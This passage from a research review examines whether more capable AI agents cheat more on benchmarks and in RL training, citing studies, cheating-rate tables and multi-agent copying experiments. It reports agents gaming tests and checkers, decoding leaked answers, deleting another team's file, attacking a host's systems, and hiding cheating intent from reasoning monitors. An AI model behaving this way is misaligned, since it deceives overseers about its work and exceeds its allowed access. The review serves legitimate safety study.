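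Hardening reduces the number of flaws, or the chance that an exploit passes, for every model at once. If designers removed three-quarters of the flaws in this example, the newer model's rate would fall from 1.2% to 0.3% without any change in the model.

In practice the factors affect one another. An agent willing to cheat will search harder and so find more flaws. Agents also try to cheat when there is no flaw to find, as they did in the sandbox that Gui cleared of later commits. Rates that include failed attempts can therefore be much higher than the product of the four factors.

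### RL strengthens whatever scores

The argument that cheating will grow with capability starts from how developers train agents. RL strengthens behaviour that earned a high score, regardless of how the agent earned it. CAISI explains that developers must design training tasks carefully, because models can otherwise settle on unintended solutions that bring a high reward.

According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team removed later commits and the usual links to the original project from the tasks it used to train an 80-billion-parameter coding model. In the later stages of RL, the agent still learned to retrieve the published fix by reconnecting to GitHub or downloading the project's history. The team kept network access because agents also needed it to install software and read documentation, but it blocked any command that both named a repository's address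 and used a network-access tool, and told the agent why the command had failed.

When the team trained the model without this blocker, the agent increasingly relied on retrieving the answer. During training with the blocker, the average number of steps per task grew from 50 to 130, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. People who read a sample of the transcripts found that the blocker had effectively eliminated this kind of cheating. However, a keyword rule can only stop the routes its designers thought of, and Rogero notes that the agents had responded to earlier restrictions by trying other commands.

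The report says that the agent learned to cheat "as model capability increases", but its data cannot separate the effects of capability and reinforcement. Each step of RL made the model better at programming and also gave it more chances to earn a reward by copying. The blocker changed only those chances, and the copying stopped, so the reward for copying was clearly necessary, though greater ability may have been necessary too.

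Other developers have reported similar effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that handled only the test cases, partly because RL had rewarded it for doing so, according to an explanation from Anthropic cited by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied cheating during RL. In one passage of the reasoning they recorded, reprinted by Rogero, a model plans to make a checking function always report success. In a 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 different beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When these conflicted, o3 mostly favoured what the program would reward, and this tendency grew stronger as training progressed.

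MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when RL rewards it for cheating. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack sharply increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research, none of which the cheating required.

### Whether the habit carries over to other tasks

Rogero considers it almost a tautology that rewarding a successful cheat makes a model more likely to repeat it in training. For benchmarks, it matters more whether the model also cheats on tasks unlike those it trained on. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this with four pairs of openly available models. Each pair consisted of a model and a version of it that had further training, including RL on reasoning tasks, mostly in mathematics and programming.

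The test had eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent has to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the test measures how much more often it omits the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. In a third, the agent has to answer a list of tasks, one of which has an empty description, and is told that the scoring function checks little more than the format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

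The RL-trained model cheated more in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, the cheating rate rose by 43% in settings without programming and roughly quadrupled (a 301% increase) in programming settings. The OLMo pair had the smallest increase. Its pre-RL model had been trained on examples written by two RL-trained models, so it may already have picked up some of their behavior.

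Part of the increase in cheating comes from greater ability, because some of the models without RL made too little progress in the more complicated settings to be able to cheat. Ability is less likely to explain the difference between the two models in RHB that DeepSeek built from the same base, since their success rates were similar and the RL-trained one still cheated far more.

Giving a model more time to reason makes it more capable without retraining it. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this way cheated more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. In the sales job, for example, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models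 cheated at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level. These effects are much smaller and less consistent than those of RL, which suggests that a model's training affects cheating more than how well it can reason through a given task.

### Stronger models find more exploits

Researchers can measure how well models find flaws by telling them to cheat, which largely removes differences in willingness. Two studies described earlier fit the argument that more capable models are better at finding flaws. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed the tests for more than twice as many SWE-bench tasks as the older Claude Sonnet 4 did, and Claude Opus 5's unaided attacks on Terminal-Bench succeeded three times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. An agent in an ordinary run doesn't search as hard as one told to cheat, so these figures show what a model can find rather than what it usually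 finds.

Models also find complicated ways to cheat without such orders. Rogero describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult questions that require searching the web. In some runs, the model worked out which benchmark the question came from, found the encrypted answers online and decoded them. Anthropic recorded two successful attempts and sixteen failures. On an early version of MirrorCode, METR found that the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of its runs, often using elaborate methods to obtain the scoring criteria.

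Gui considers such searches a shortcut that models learned from training tasks with leaked answers, not a sign of intelligence. Gui's evidence is that different models searched in similar ways. They typically looked first for later commits, then in the part of git's storage that programmers rarely open, and finally across the rest of the disk for newer copies of the code. All the models had the same instructions and tools, so Gui attributes the differences between them to training.

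Models could also have similar habits because they presumably all learned git from the same public manuals. Gui did not train any models, so the Qwen experiment is more direct evidence that models learn this behaviour from leaky tasks. If Gui is right, some of what looks like greater skill at finding flaws would disappear in models trained only on clean tasks.

### Harder tasks leave fewer honest passes

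Harder tasks can also increase the share of rewarded runs that involve cheating. Suppose that during training an agent tries an exploit in 5% of its runs and the exploit always works. On an easy task, the agent succeeds honestly in 60% of the other runs, so 57% of all runs earn a reward honestly and 5% earn one by cheating. Cheating then accounts for 8% of rewarded runs. If the task is so hard that honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, honest successes fall to 4.75% of all runs, and cheating accounts for 51% of rewarded runs.

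Many RL methods also strengthen an action in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. On the easy task, the average reward is 0.62, so a successful exploit exceeds it by 0.38. On the hard task, the average is about 0.10, so the same exploit exceeds it by about 0.90 and gets more than twice the reinforcement.

Runs outside training show a similar pattern. Gui found that agents usually first attempted the task honestly and searched for the answer when they got stuck. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The contest problems used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues are a counterexample, although cheating on their hard set required more skill.

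However, any given task is easier for a more capable model, so this premise predicts more cheating only if tasks become harder as models improve. Training tasks generally do become harder. The Qwen team removed tasks that its model found too easy, and Gui selects tasks that a model solves only some of the time, because a model learns little from tasks it always passes or always fails. On a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, the premise predicts less cheating, since stronger models can do more of the tasks honestly.

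The three premises are therefore reasonably well supported, but they do not establish that stronger models cheat more overall. Better models find more flaws, and careless RL makes them more willing to use those flaws. Developers can also train models to be less willing, so researchers have to measure the net effect.

### What comparisons between models have found

Rogero reviews several comparisons and calls the results mixed. In Cursor's review, more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, except among Claude models. SpecBench showed less reward hacking in more capable models. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

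These studies measure different parts of the four-factor product. ImpossibleBench puts a flaw in every task, and the agent sees the flaw as soon as it runs the tests, so the result depends mainly on whether the agent chooses to cheat and can write code that passes. Cursor's review also reflects how well each agent searched the web. The SpecBench result is the weakest evidence about cheating, because the gap that Zhao and colleagues measure also reflects ordinary programming errors. That gap can shrink as a model gets better at programming, even if the model is just as willing to cheat.

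The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. It reports how often 20 models cheated while completing ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant.

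| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Small differences in the table mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Faisal gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If each of the 25 scenarios were run five times, a single cheating run would amount to 0.8%. The 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol is not a multiple of that, so some scenarios must have had more runs, but the lowest rates probably still rest on very few cases of cheating. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

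Gray Swan's definition of cheating is wider than most. It includes tampering with the scoring function, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A benchmark designer would call this a harmful side effect if the scoring function wasn't meant to check for it, so Gray Swan's cheating rates don't estimate the rate of false passes on a coding benchmark.

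Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models cannot learn them in training. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it has a written policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal.

### Difficulty, detection and developers' training

Some of the strongest models in Gray Swan's table have the lowest cheating rates. This doesn't show that capability reduces cheating, because at least three other differences between the models could produce the same ranking.

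One factor is how hard the tasks are for the model. Suppose two models are equally inclined to cheat, and each does so on half of the tasks it cannot do honestly. If the weaker model cannot do 60% of the tasks honestly, it cheats on 30% of all tasks. If the stronger model cannot do 10% honestly, it cheats on 5%. On a harder set, where the stronger model also cannot do 60% honestly, it would cheat on 30% too. METR's long tasks may therefore reveal cheating that shorter tests do not.

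Uneven detection can also distort a ranking. If two models both cheat in 10% of runs, but reviewers catch 90% of one model's cheating and 50% of the other's, the published rates will be 9% and 5%. LLM judges have more trouble catching cheats in large projects and cheats that take an understanding of the task's purpose to recognize. More capable models are presumably better at producing such cheats, so their published rates may be too low. Benchmarks with planted exploits, such as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoid this problem, but only for those exploits.

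The largest differences in cheating seem to come from how developers train their models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the most cheating in xAI's Grok 4 and the least in two Claude models, and the later Grok 4.7 has the second-highest rate in the part of Gray Swan's results that Faisal reports. Leading models also differed widely on Ozer and Nti's small Python tasks, where Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run. The differences in ability between these models are far too small to explain such a contrast.

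Comparing models from the same developer removes some of this variation, but the results are still mixed. In Gray Swan's test, Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. In Cursor's study, Claude Opus 4.8 relied on leaked answers much more than the older Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Flash models are smaller and cheaper, so their training may differ in many ways besides its date.

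A model's rank also depends on the kind of cheating. Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat from another agent, whereas Hu and colleagues (2026), whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A model that rarely cheats in one test may still cheat in another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated.

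A better test of whether more capable models cheat more would compare versions of one model that differ only in capability, use tasks that are equally hard for each version, and have software record each use of an exploit. None of these studies meets all three conditions. The evidence so far shows that capability alone does not determine how often a model cheats, but it does not rule out that greater capability raises the rate when training stays the same.

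### Rare cheating can still be serious

The evidence is clearer for more sophisticated cheating than for more frequent cheating. Rogero concludes that more capable models cheat in more elaborate ways but leaves open whether they cheat more often. In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to beat a cybersecurity benchmark attacked the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face.

In a cheating rate, such an attack and a hard-coded answer each count as one case. This is reasonable for judging a benchmark's accuracy, because each produces at most one false pass, but not for judging safety. Gui therefore grades each attempt by how far the agent goes beyond what a programmer could legitimately use. Reading a later commit is low severity, recovering deleted commits from git's storage is high, and searching outside the project or probing the sandbox is critical.

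Small tests can also miss rare events. If no serious case occurs in 125 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4% (a standard approximation divides 3 by the number of runs). A developer that runs an agent a million times could then see thousands of serious cases. To rule them out, an evaluator cannot rely on a low average and needs either far more runs or tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

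### How one agent's cheating spreads to others

Almost all these rates come from agents working alone. Vaid tested what happens when agents can see each other's work, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a contest problem from ImpossibleBench with one wrong test. Its instructions forbade cheating and told it to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

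Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled by whether it had passed the visible tests and was therefore accepted. The record was empty in the first round, but 33% of agents still cheated, mainly because of the sentence in their instructions about how acceptance worked. Once an agent could see an accepted cheat in the record, it cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that saw only honest work.

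Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three, rarely cheated until it saw an example. Testing each agent alone would have ranked GPT-4.1 as the most honest, but after one example it cheated more than Terra did. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

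Vaid considers two explanations for the spread. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show the agent a method that works. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%, though the code was the same. Admitting that the test was faulty also cut GPT-4.1's rate from 86% to 44%. But agents still copied many cheats marked as rejected, which suggests that the method matters too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) also cheated.

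A shared record lets the whole team use a flaw that one agent finds. If each of 16 agents has a 10% chance of finding a flaw alone, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. The record also seems to make agents more willing to use the flaw. Evaluators who test teams should therefore expect cheating runs to cluster, and the usual margins of error will be too narrow because they treat runs as independent.

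Cheating can also carry over to a new task. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record for that problem, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task, as most benchmarks do, should prevent much of this carry-over.

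To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheat does not always spread.

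Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted in the record. In a team of six with one cheater, a single warning cut the number of agents that cheated from 61 to 12 out of 80, and a second warning cut it to 2. Vaid recommends that software label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep many false successes out of the record. Deleting rejected cheats might also help, but this remains untested.

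The experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly once it begins, but not how often it begins in real groups of agents.

### Training models not to cheat

Developers can reduce cheating by repairing the tasks they train on, as the Qwen team did, or by changing what the model learns from a successful exploit. An advantage of repair is that developers don't have to judge the model's intentions. Rogero finds general agreement that making tasks harder to exploit reduces cheating, but doubts that developers can remove every exploit.

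An alternative is to penalise cheating whenever a monitor detects it. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, an honest failure 0 and a detected cheat −1. If the monitor catches 80% of cheats, the average reward for cheating is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model does better to fail honestly. But a subtler cheat that the monitor catches only 30% of the time earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. RL would then discourage the obvious cheats and reinforce the subtler ones.

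Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning and could detect reward hacking in programming tasks. According to Vaid's summary, when they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model hard against it, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed that it intended to.

Training that penalises only a model's final actions may still teach it to conceal cheating in its reasoning. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which this happened, and the concealment carried over to tasks the models had not seen before. A low cheating rate after such training is therefore more convincing if it comes from records of the agent's actions, such as whether it used planted exploits, than if it comes from a judge that relies on the agent's explanations.

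Ordinary training on human preferences is also only a partial remedy. Rogero reports that when Anthropic applied it to a model that had learned to reward hack, the resulting misbehaviour disappeared from casual conversations but remained in more complex tasks. A developer that tested only casual conversations would have concluded that the problem was solved.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may use exploits. Rewarding a model for cheating without permission reinforces disobedience, but a model that has permission is still following its instructions when it uses the same exploit. The developers leave the permission out when they deploy the model, hoping it will then follow ordinary instructions and do the task properly. According to Rogero, this worked better than the other remedies at preventing reward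 hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour, although researchers do not understand well why it works.

Inoculation also has known gaps. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), whom Rogero cites, found that common remedies for this wider misbehaviour can hide it, so that it reappears only in certain contexts. Vaid's experiments suggest that one such context could be a prompt that describes how acceptance works. A single sentence of this kind made many agents cheat, even though another instruction forbade cheating. A model that has learned to cheat when it has permission might mistake such a sentence for permission. Nobody has yet tested whether inoculated models are more prone to this mistake, and MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation only in combination with other safeguards.

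Permitting a model to use exploits does not make a faulty training task useful. The model still earns its reward without doing the work, so it learns less about programming than it would from a sound task. But permission gives the model a reason to use exploits openly, which lets developers find and repair the flaws in their scoring functions.
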